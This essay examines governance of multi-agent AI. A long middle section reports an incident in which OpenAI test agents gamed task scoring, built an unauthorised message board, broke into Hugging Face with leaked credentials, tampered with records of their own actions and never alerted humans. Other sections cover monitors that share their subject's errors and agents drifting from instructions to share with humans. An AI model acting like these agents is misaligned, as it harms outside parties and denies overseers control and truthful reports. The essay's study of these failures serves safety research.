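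Copying makes an error hard to remove. Correcting the agent that made the mistake doesn't correct the others, and a new agent that starts work with the shared notes will use the wrong price too. Some acts also can't be reversed. The company may be able to cancel an order, but if an agent has published the customers' home addresses, the group can only try to prevent a repeat.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

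In the best-documented case of a large group of agents going wrong, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI gives its explanation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

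OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and, in these tests, without internet access. But they all installed software from one shared service. On 12 May, during training, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began to leave notes too, and by the end of the month some had used the service to reach the internet.

According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw some of this activity as early as late May. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff found that agents in a cybersecurity test were using the service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not yet know about the message board.

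By the next day, agents had built another one, which about 1,200 of them used over the following days. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. By the following afternoon, agents were running commands on the company's servers, and they later took more credentials and some private data. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

In the tests, each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret code as proof. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the codes without solving the tasks. But some had read the paper describing the test, and the group came to believe that an automatic scorer would examine their records and reject any code obtained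 by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed with the codes they already had.

OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: cheating for reward, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. Training had reinforced some of the cheating. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

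Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began to spread rapidly, more than 90% joined. A few refused because they considered the attack unethical.

The group was quite good at correcting mistakes in its methods. After one agent tried a risky experiment and never returned, others warned everyone not to repeat it. When one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Agents could also call for a pause or veto a plan, and they used one veto on ethical grounds. An agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agreed not to.

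But the agents very rarely used these methods to question the attack itself. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it. Others took their concerns to the message board that agents were using to run the attack.

The agents did not end the attack themselves. At around 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face's security team and AI agents had detected the intrusion, and the company locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

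Other agents continued to attack OpenAI's internal systems until a security alert on 19 July. That day, agents running on a different model found digital keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the shared service. OpenAI then stopped the tests, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on the research model's family. On 29 July, it found another version still running and shut that down too.

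People at OpenAI noticed the problem, but they did not trace it fully or remove its cause. Erasing the messages delayed it by about two days. OpenAI already used software that monitors models' written reasoning, and estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It had not turned this monitoring on for these tests, but now requires it for tests and training with tools at this level of capability. OpenAI is also training models to report broken tasks or stop safely, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

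### Does the incident count against designed conditions?

Törnberg treats the incident as a reason to design better institutions. Nobody had designed rules for how the agents should deal with each other, because they were not supposed to meet. They had no official channel for reporting misconduct and no safe way to give up on an impossible task. The agents responded to these poor conditions much as an economist might expect.

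Even so, the incident should worry anyone who relies on institutions. Isolation was a condition OpenAI had designed, and the agents broke it. They also attacked the records that penalties would depend on. At least 20% showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained some false output. Wijk and colleagues found examples that were small tests, but could not rule out subtler ones. A governance graph like the one in the pricing experiment would be useless if agents could rewrite the evidence.

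The agents' training and instructions mattered too. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The comparison does not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software.

The incident is therefore weak evidence against well-designed institutions, because the agents didn't have one, but much stronger evidence against expecting good institutions to emerge by themselves. Within five days, the agents had rules for shared equipment and a way to verify identities, and they used both when they tried to cheat. A fairer test would give the same model the same impossible tasks, but also a way to reach a person who answers and a reward for correctly reporting that a task can't be solved.

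In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) also compares weak safeguards to inadequate doses of antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria that can then pass on their resistance. Agents that repeatedly meet weak safeguards can learn to get round them and leave the method in files for other agents. Chassang therefore wants developers to contain misbehaving agents early and track down everything they have written. Because no central monitor can watch every exchange, he also suggests training agents to recognise misconduct in others, keep the evidence and report it.

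### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

The false belief about the scorer persisted among hundreds of capable agents. Nearly all of them ran on the same model, and those that had read the paper shared their conclusion on the message board. An agent could test the belief only by submitting its answer, which ended its run. Adding reviewers who reasoned the same way would not have helped much.

Suppose five reviewers each reach the wrong verdict 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

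10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If five reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. But if the five are copies that always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

Real reviewers will usually be somewhere in between. Suppose that a flaw in the shared model misleads all five in 5% of cases, that their other errors are independent, and that each reviewer is still wrong 10% of the time overall. The majority is then wrong about 5.1% of the time. Using a hundred such reviewers would not bring this below 5%.

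Shared errors also remove the warning that disagreement provides. Five independent reviewers would all be wrong only once in 100,000 cases, so when the majority is wrong, there is nearly always a dissenter whose objection someone could investigate. Five identical copies would always agree, so an institution that investigates only when its members disagree would never notice their mistakes.

Wijk and colleagues ran into this problem during their own investigation. They could not read all the records, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. When one agent submitted a malicious change to private code under an innocent description, the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers asked for a second review, and another copy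 of the model suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved it. The researchers found no sign that either copy was lying, but were not confident that they would have detected a lie.

Using different models should reduce shared errors, though models trained on similar data may still share some. Reviewers can also become less independent when they communicate. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites experiments in which debating agents abandoned correct answers, and others in which whole groups got stuck in states that went against their members' preferences. These findings support Törnberg's rule that reviewers should record their views before seeing anyone else's.

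### Conventions and biases that no single model has

Groups of AI agents can develop errors that no individual agent had at the start. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) showed this with a simple game. In groups of 24 copies of a model, two agents at a time each named a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five games and was not told it belonged to a group.

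For all four models in the study, the whole group eventually settled on one letter. Some letters won much more often than others, though all should have been equally likely to win. The clearest evidence comes from a version with only two letters, Q and M. Copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which is no different from chance. By the third game, they chose it 56.3% of the time.

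The difference came from how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed in the opposite order went back to Q only 45% of the time. As more agents played M, their partners remembered more games with M, and the small advantage grew. A developer who tested the model alone, with no memory of earlier games, would have found no preference to correct.

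Once a group had settled on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a different one. The proportion of these agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reports that the proportion was 25% in experiments with people. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that the threshold for AI agents also varies with the size of the population. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that in groups that mix models, the stronger model's convention takes over.

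When the threshold for changing a group's convention is low, a few reliable agents might correct a harmful convention, but a few hostile ones could introduce one. Designers can't assume that a group that resisted a hostile minority of 10% last year will do so again after a model update.

These experiments used arbitrary letters, and the models in the original study date from 2023 and 2024. Agents might defend a convention about honesty more firmly than a preference for the letter M. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes social simulations with language models as a still unreliable method. But even if the exact thresholds do not carry over, the basic result means that developers have to test groups as well as individual agents.

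### The farming game

A group can also drift because some of its members grow faster than others. Chassang studies this with a game in which AI agents run farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. Each round has four stages:

1. Each agent chooses which seeds to plant.
2. Each barley farmer meets a hops farmer. If both agree to trade, they can make beer.
3. Each agent sends some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion.
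4. Some farms close and new ones replace them. The more an agent has invested, the more likely it is to win a new farm, which inherits its principles.

In the mathematical version, an agent chooses the share *s* that it sends to humans to maximise log(1 − *s*) + *a* log *s*, where *a* is the weight it gives to human welfare. The best choice is

*s* = *a*/(1 + *a*)

An agent with *a* = 1 sends half its beer, one with *a* = 0.25 sends a fifth, and one with *a* = 0 sends nothing.

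Sending beer to humans slows a farm's growth. If half the farms send half their beer and the others send none, the farms that send none can invest twice as much and will start two-thirds of the new farms. They gradually come to dominate, even if no agent changes its attitude toward humans.

Chassang compares four kinds of agent that might resist this:

- Plain altruists share their beer and trade with anyone. Selfish agents soon outgrow them.
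- Enforcers share and refuse to trade with agents that don't. This works at first, but once everybody shares, an agent can drop the refusal rule at no cost. When enough agents have dropped it, selfish ones can trade again.
- Recursive enforcers also refuse to trade with anyone who lacks the same trading rules, including this one. An agent that drops the rule therefore loses its trading partners, and a single deviant dies out.
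- Pragmatic enforcers share and restrict trade only while they are a large majority. Otherwise, they behave like selfish agents.

Recursive enforcers have trouble when several deviants appear close together. If they send half their beer to humans, they outgrow selfish agents only while they hold more than two-thirds of the farms. Below that share, they refuse too many trades to keep up. In Chassang's model with ten such farms and very rare mutations, the population is made up of recursive enforcers only about 0.2% of the time, and the figure falls as the number of farms grows. Pragmatic enforcers avoid this problem because they stop making sacrifices for their principles when they are losing. If they set their thresholds high enough, then for at least half the time all the farms are pragmatic and share their beer.

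Chassang then ran the game with AI agents, using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna for every decision. There were 10 runs for each kind of agent, each with 100 farms and 100 rounds. The agents followed short written principles, which they revised after every round based on their results. The pragmatic agents were milder than in the theory. They were to send 30% even when a trading partner would not commit to sharing, and to relax their trading rules when the average share across all farms fell below 40%.

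| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans (units) | Total beer made (units) | Trades accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Recursive enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Recursive enforcers sent humans a larger share than ordinary enforcers but hardly any more beer, because their refusals reduced production. Pragmatic enforcers did best on both measures. However, sharing declined in every version. The first three kinds of agent sent about 6% in the last 20 rounds, although all had been instructed at the start to send at least half.

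The agents usually weakened the instruction, added conditions to it, or crowded it out with useful notes about seeds, and rarely deleted it. Late in the game, many still had some wording about humans. Refusals to trade lasted longer than sharing, so the population kept part of the enforcement after much of its purpose was gone.

The game cannot predict how fast real agents would drift, because Chassang set high rates of replacement and revision to save money on the simulations. The results also depend on agents being able to read each other's principles before trading. A developer can publish the principles it gives a model, but outsiders would struggle to check that an agent applies them to every decision, so an agent with generous principles could pass inspection and still act selfishly. Chassang suggests judging agents by their past choices instead, which would again require reliable records.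 The method also requires many separate producers, since an agent that makes everything itself doesn't need trading partners.

### Losing influence without a revolt

Some people fear that human influence will shrink in much the same way in the real economy, which is often called gradual disempowerment. This could happen without any AI system disobeying, unlike a sudden takeover by more capable systems. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems filled most of these roles, an organisation that still spent money on people, or waited for their decisions, could lose to rivals that did not.

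Even a small difference in growth would matter over time. Suppose two firms start out the same size. One leaves all its decisions to AI agents and grows by 10% a year, while the other keeps people in charge of important decisions and grows by 8%. After 30 years, the more careful firm accounts for 37% of their combined size, and after 100 years for 14%. Its managers might well give up human control long before then, through steps that each seem reasonable. A bank could let agents approve small loans, then large ones, and eventually let them choose the agents that check the approvals. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that, because AI systems spread and change so quickly, small changes in incentives or regulation can have large effects that depend on what came before.

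One reply is that a cost puts a business at a disadvantage only if its rivals can avoid it. If every farm had to send half its beer to humans, the generous farms would be at no disadvantage. Governments could likewise require every bank to keep people in charge of certain decisions. Chassang's game excludes this possibility by design, since the humans in it cannot tax or close farms. Real governments can, though a country that used this power might lose business to one that didn't.

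People also own most companies and buy what they make, so firms that serve people should grow. This helps only as long as people can tell which AI systems are useful. Chassang discusses an earlier model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which humans remain in charge, but AI systems that promote themselves attract resources out of proportion to what they contribute, and the production of final goods collapses.

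Experiments with people are more encouraging. Han and colleagues cite work in which a few participants who always cooperated kept cooperation going among more selfish ones. But Chassang's problem is harder, because cooperation within a group usually makes the group richer, while beer sent to humans leaves the agents' economy and doesn't help it grow.

Developers can also prevent some of the drift directly. Farms in the game rewrite their own principles, but a company can block an agent from editing its principles and restore the original version every morning. That would remove one source of variation, but customers could still switch to less scrupulous agents, and agents could still pick up new aims while working, as OpenAI's agents did from the message board.

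The worry plausibly describes the direction in which competition pushes, but not necessarily what will happen. The replies to it depend mostly on people using powers they have now, such as law and ownership. These powers would be harder to use if officials and owners came to rely on AI systems to tell them what was going on.

### What lasting self-correction would look like

Researchers do not yet have a suitable population of agents in which to observe lasting self-correction. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a real society of agents needs individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population whose members interact over time. They find that existing systems have only some of these features.

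Researchers could build such a population and plant errors in it, including a false fact, a harmful convention, a rule with a loophole and a mistake that every copy of the main model tends to make. They would measure how long the group took to report each error, how many of the affected agents it found, how much of the damage it reversed and whether it changed the rule responsible. Comparison groups of the same models would work under different rules or direct human supervision.

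A group also has to correct errors faster than its agents copy them. If each mistaken agent misleads an average of 0.8 others before somebody corrects it, a single error will affect about five agents in total and die out. If each misleads an average of 1.2 others, the error can keep spreading until it runs out of agents to mislead. Researchers could track this number as they add agents or make them faster.

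To test whether a group's ability to correct errors lasts, the researchers would replace half the agents with a newer model, erase some of the shared notes and plant the same errors again. A group that has really changed its rules should do better the second time. OpenAI's first repair failed this kind of test when the message board came back.

Some of the planted errors should benefit the agents. A group has a strong reason to fix a mistake that stops it from reaching its goals, and OpenAI's agents did that without help. It would be much better evidence if agents reported a scoring fault that was earning them extra points, or restored a share for humans that had been slowing the agents' growth, when they had no reason to think anyone was checking.

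## Who sets the rules and who answers when they fail

Someone has to decide what counts as an error before anyone can test whether a group of agents corrects its errors. In the farming game, Chassang decided that farms should send at least half their beer to humans. In a real economy people would argue about the share, and whoever won would have a good deal of power. Every alternative to direct control similarly gives someone power, whether the people who write a list of forbidden acts, those who choose the measure for a performance standard, or the company or agency that designs a market for agents.

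Companies know the most about their own systems but also have the most to gain from weak rules. Elected governments have a better claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, but they employ few people who could write a technical test for a new model. Much of the disagreement about AI regulation is over how to divide rule-making between them. People also disagree about who should pay when no single agent or firm caused the harm.

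### Making firms manage their own risks

Management-based regulation, the macro-means type in Coglianese's scheme, leaves most technical decisions to the companies. A company must work out how its system could cause harm, write a plan to prevent it, follow the plan, check the results and revise the plan. The regulator makes sure the company does this but does not prescribe the safeguards.

Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) that AI needs rules of this kind because it is too varied for guardrails, by which they mean fixed rules for companies. To write a fixed rule, a regulator has to know in advance what the product does, what harm it causes and why. Regulators can know this about car brakes, and Coglianese and Crum accept that AI-assisted brakes could take the same test as any others. But people use a single language model for research, drafting and coding, and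 both the models and their uses change quickly. A fixed rule can also fail to prevent the harm it was written for. If a regulator forbids developers to use race as a variable, a model can still learn from postcodes to discriminate by race, and the ban may stop the developers from checking whether it does.

Coglianese and Crum would rather put AI on a "leash", which lets a firm take its system in new directions as long as somebody keeps overseeing it. The firm would document what the system is for, list the ways it could fail, attack it in tests before release and collect reports of harm afterwards. A more dangerous system would need stricter oversight, such as more frequent monitoring or a regulator's approval of the firm's plan. The approach has worked elsewhere. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that made companies plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after similar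 planning rules for food safety.

Fixed tests for language models are possible, though. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a Chinese standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Nobody knows how the standard affects the quality and cost of the models. Writing such a test for an agent's conduct over a month of office work would also be much harder.

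Under management-based regulation, firms may comply only on paper. Suppose two developers write the same 60-page safety plan. When a test goes badly, one delays the release, while the other files the result and releases the model anyway. Anyone who reads only the plans will think the firms equally safe. Coglianese and Crum accept that firms can come to treat compliance as a formality, and conclude that auditors must have access to information about how a system is trained and operated.

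One of Coglianese and Crum's own examples shows how a leash can fail. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a dark road in Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but could not classify her correctly. The company's human oversight consisted of a person in the car who was supposed to take over but was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night, which is plausible if the reviewer knew a lot about self-driving cars.

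Hadfield and Clark object instead that a duty to manage risk leaves open how much risk is acceptable. In the 2023 version of *Regulatory Markets*, they criticised the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, for leaving such choices to private standards bodies. At the best-known of these, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), technical committees consist of industry experts, most of whom work for the companies that will adopt the standards. The public has to pay to read the standards, and Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on 14 of them. Few people mind if engineers set the size of screw threads this way. But ISO has also published a document on bias in AI, and societies normally leave it to legislatures, judges and juries to decide whether a hiring system treats people fairly.

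### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark want governments to choose the goals and competing private regulators to work out how to reach them. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would oversee. Their most detailed example is about the risk that the most advanced models could help terrorists make biological weapons.

1. The government sets a date by which every developer of such models must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
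2. It also sets the outcome, which is high confidence that a model does not make such an attack easier.
3. A panel of experts examines the testing companies that apply, and the government licenses those whose methods are good enough.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed company and pays for its services. It can switch to another if that one is cheaper or more efficient.
5. The private regulator tests the developer's models. With the government's authority, it can also impose requirements and collect fines.
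6. The government keeps checking the regulators' results, and can restrict, suspend or revoke a licence.

The scheme's main attraction is that it would encourage investment in better tests. A company that invented one could make money from it, whereas public agencies seldom have the funds or the freedom to take that risk. The scheme could also work across borders without a treaty. If several countries licensed the same regulator, a developer could use it to enter all of their markets, while each country kept its own targets.

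Since developers choose and pay their regulators, critics expect the regulators to compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark reply that regulators should be able to compete only on cost and efficiency, because one that misses the government's target will lose its licence. Rivals would have a reason to expose a regulator that cheated. The government would also have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

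This reply works only if regulators believe they could lose their licences. Suppose a licence is worth $50 million in future profits, and a regulator could earn an extra $3 million by going easy on its clients. If the government has a 10% chance of catching it and always revokes the licence, the regulator would lose $5 million on average, more than it gains. If the government revokes the licence in only half the cases it catches, the average loss falls to $2.5 million, and going easy becomes profitable. A government might well hesitate to revoke a licence if the clients had no other regulator to turn to. Hadfield and Clark concede that an industry with only two or three developers may be too small to support several regulators, which is a serious problem for the most advanced models.

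Outcomes are even harder to measure when the harm is rare. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year under a lax regulator and a 0.1% chance under a strict one. After ten years, the lax regulator has a 90% chance of a clean record and the strict one 99%, so their records will probably look the same. A government can count self-driving car accidents, but for biological weapons the expert panel would have to judge the regulators' methods, which would require much of the technical knowledge that the market was supposed to supply.

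Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that similar arrangements have failed before. Credit rating agencies, which were shielded from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight, failed badly before the financial crisis of 2008. American aviation officials, who had too little money for oversight, relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft before two 737 MAX airliners crashed. Hadfield and Clark conclude that their model cannot make up for a government that is unwilling to regulate.

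*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests three possible safeguards for a private regulator: making its staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off its board, or capping the proportion of its staff who come from the industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that successful private regulation could, over time, discourage governments from building their own expertise. But it adds that private regulation may work better when the government might step in, which is a reason for governments to stay capable of doing so.

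### Partial adoption in the United States

American states have begun to adopt parts of the idea. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, but those that do may pay market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. This rules out a bonus for a good result, but a verifier may still hope that the client will hire it again.

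If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have required courts to presume that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but victims would have borne more of the losses from a certifier's mistakes.

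A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state, avoid financial ties that would impair their objectivity, and keep their reports for at least ten years, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Newsom has ordered officials to open the register in 2027. He also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether to place verifiers inside the leading AI companies.

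Adoption elsewhere is more tentative. According to Fathom (2026), which campaigns for the model, Virginia passed a law in April 2026 that requires a study of it. Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme. In Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 to create what Fathom calls a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers.

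Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, makes large developers pay for an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). But it does not license the auditors, whereas California will officially recognise verifiers without requiring anyone to hire them. A full regulatory market would combine compulsory audits with officially approved auditors. It would also need the government to set a required outcome, which neither state has done.

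### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois regulate the largest developers of advanced models. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* summarizes the main duties under California's SB 53. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives California's and New York's deadlines for reporting incidents.

| Duty | Where and when | Kind of rule |
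|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan for managing serious risks | California since January 2026; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | Risk management |
| Report serious safety incidents | California within 15 days; New York within 72 hours; also Illinois | Act |
| Protect employees who report serious risks | California | Act |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit | Illinois from 2028 | Risk management |
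| Register before auditing AI systems for compliance | California from 2029 | Act (by the auditor) |
| Give the federal government early access to new models | Federal framework of June 2026, officially voluntary | Act |

Publishing a plan is an act, but the duty to do so belongs under risk management because the firm decides what the plan contains. Incident reports concern bad outcomes, but a developer breaks the rule by failing to report, whatever harm the incident caused. Unlike Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, none of these duties forbids a particular use of AI. None penalises a developer because its model caused harm, since the states leave such harm mostly to ordinary liability law.

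The Illinois audit is meant to keep companies from complying only on paper. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees it as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. But The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) describes the auditor's task as checking whether the company followed its safety plan. A company that promises very little will easily pass such an audit. Unless somebody also judges the plan itself, the audit may encourage vague promises.

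Finding auditors will also be difficult. The law requires them to have demonstrated competence and no shared financial interest with the developer, but there is no licence for auditors, and no professional body disciplines bad ones. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against its own procedures but have little experience of advanced AI. Specialist laboratories understand the models but often have research ties with the companies that make them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators.

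The penalties may not make up for weak audits. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue.

The federal framework gives officials much more power, with far less public law behind it. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement in which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that this is a licensing system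 in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. Officials who can stop a dangerous release quickly may prevent harm that no audit would catch in time. However, if nobody outside government knows what standard they apply, developers can't prepare for it and the public can't tell whether officials are being too strict, too lenient or biased.

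### Who pays when agents are copied or share the blame

Most of these duties fall on developers, but agents in use also have operators. Unlike the agent, an operator has assets to lose. It also has a legal address, chose to use the agent and can switch it off. If duties stay with the operator, they still apply no matter how many copies of the agent there are or how often the operator replaces them.

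This works only if people can find the operator. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, therefore proposes that the law require autonomous agents to be registered and identified, which would give legal force to the technical systems for identifying them. The most advanced models would also have to be registered. But registration would do more to govern honest and careless operators than criminals, who are unlikely to register. Hadfield and Clark warn that governments will struggle to regulate bad actors as powerful models spread across the internet.

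Even when everyone knows who ran an agent, the operator may not be the only one at fault. In the AISI incident, the institute had left internet access open and turned off the misuse filters, while Anthropic had trained the model that attacked a stranger's software project. If the law held only the operator liable, the developer would have too little reason to fix the model. Careless operators would be excused if liability fell only on the developer. It makes sense to divide responsibility according to what each could have changed, although courts would need good records to do that.

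Responsibility is harder to assign when harm comes from interaction. Suppose the phantom reservations of the three booking services cost the restaurants $900,000. Each service can say that its own reservations would have done little damage if the others had behaved differently. The state could charge the services according to their share of all bookings, so that one with half the bookings would pay $450,000. This would compensate the restaurants, but a service that stopped making phantom reservations would pay the same as before. A charge for each unused reservation would give the services a reason to stop. But somebody would first have to notice that unused reservations were the problem, which is easy in this example but may be very hard in a market with thousands of agents.

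The designer of the conditions could also be held responsible. If all the reservations go through one platform, it can see the pattern and prevent the harm by requiring deposits across the whole market, which no single booking service or restaurant could do. But many agents will deal with each other directly, in markets that nobody designed. In those cases, a common fund paid for by a small levy on operators could compensate the victims, though it would do little to prevent further failures.

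### Who agreed to the conditions?

A platform that can prevent this kind of harm can also steer everyone who uses it. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) shows how simple the steering can be, at least in a small simulation. Agents pick apples and can temporarily knock each other out of the game. The apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many are left nearby. A program ranks whole games by a measure the researchers choose, such as equality or peace. A second program learns from these rankings to reward individual actions that belong to better games, and the agents learn from the rewards. When the researchers changed only the measure, which the agents never saw, the same method steered the agents towards a different goal.

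Whoever picks the measure makes a political choice. The equality formula in Caftory and colleagues' study gives three agents with one apple each a perfect score of 1, but gives agents with 10, 10 and 13 apples only about 0.94. Most people would rather live in the second group, but a designer who cared only about equality would steer towards the first. The researchers tested their method in only one game. They say such methods also offer a way to study how to influence human societies, which raises ethical questions about control.

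These questions become practical once agents act for people. If a city runs a market in which personal assistants plan journeys, and raises the price of driving at rush hour, it has in effect introduced a road toll. Drivers can see an ordinary toll, complain about it and vote against the mayor who introduced it, but when an assistant moves a trip to ten o'clock to avoid that price, its user may never learn that there was one. A private platform could use the same method to increase its profits.

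The people affected may also have had no part in making the rules. In the pricing experiment, the governance graph was meant to protect customers, who did not write it and could not appeal against it. Defenders of designed conditions can reply that this is true of most markets, and that people who dislike the rules can go elsewhere. That reply is fair for a journal such as MoltJournal, since authors can submit to another one, but much weaker for a job applicant if most employers use the same hiring system. In the fishing communities that Ostrom studied, by contrast, those who lived under the rules often helped to make them.

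In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat AI governance as a question of how to divide power. They argue that some AI systems now have so much influence on information and decisions that they function as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and they want constitutional checks among all four. In a market for agents, such checks could mean that the company that writes the rules does not also judge disputes about them. *The Digital Gorilla* does not claim that AI systems are persons, and it notes that the law lacks a clear account of who is responsible when a company's system in effect makes the decisions. Calling the system an actor could make this problem worse if it lets the company blame the system.

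### Evidence that could narrow the disagreement

Comparing Illinois with states that do not require audits will probably reveal little, because the same few companies sell the same models in all of them. A better test would be to give auditors a developer's records with planted faults, such as a safety test that nobody ran, an incident that nobody reported and a plan that leaves out an obvious danger. The developer would pay some of the auditors, and a public fund would pay the others and assign them at random. If both groups found the same number of faults, the conflict of interest would matter less than critics fear. If both groups approved the plan with the missing danger, the law would need to set a standard for the plans.

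Lawyers could test accountability in a similar way. They could take real incidents and invented ones, such as the phantom reservations, and work out who would have to pay under each law and whether they could afford it. If they found that usually nobody would have to pay when several operators were involved, the case for a common fund or for duties on platforms would be much stronger.

No experiment can decide whether a market should favour equality or total output. But researchers can ask people living under a set of conditions whether they know what those conditions are, and check records to see whether an objection has ever changed them.
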